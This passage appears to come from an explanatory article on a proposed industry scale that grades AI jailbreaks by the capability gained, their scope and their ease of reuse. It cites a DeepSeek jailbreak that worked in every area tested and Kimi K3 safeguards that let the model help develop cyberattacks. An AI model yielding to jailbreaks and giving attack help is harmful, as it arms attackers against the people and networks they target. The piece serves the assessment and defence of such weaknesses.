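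In a count of jailbreaks, a prompt that produces one rude reply counts the same as one that reliably gives help with a weapon. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers, proposed a scale for telling them apart. The scale resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to use.

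Judging by the 2026 results, the old DeepSeek jailbreak would rate high on scope, since it worked in every area tested, and on ease, since anyone could copy it. The capability an attacker gains depends on the model. According to NIST, the UK and US institutes found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, so the same lapse in one of those models would give an attacker more capability.

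Software companies score flaws because they expect to keep finding them and need to decide which to fix first. By proposing a similar scale, the Forum treats jailbreaks as a continuing problem to manage. This fits the UK institute's experience of breaking every system it tested, and Davies's view that developers are still "a long way from cracking it" against determined attackers.

The scale also measures how easily other people can reuse a jailbreak, while the institute's hours and FAR.AI's dollars measure only the work of finding one. A prompt that takes an expert seven hours to develop may take the next person only minutes to copy.
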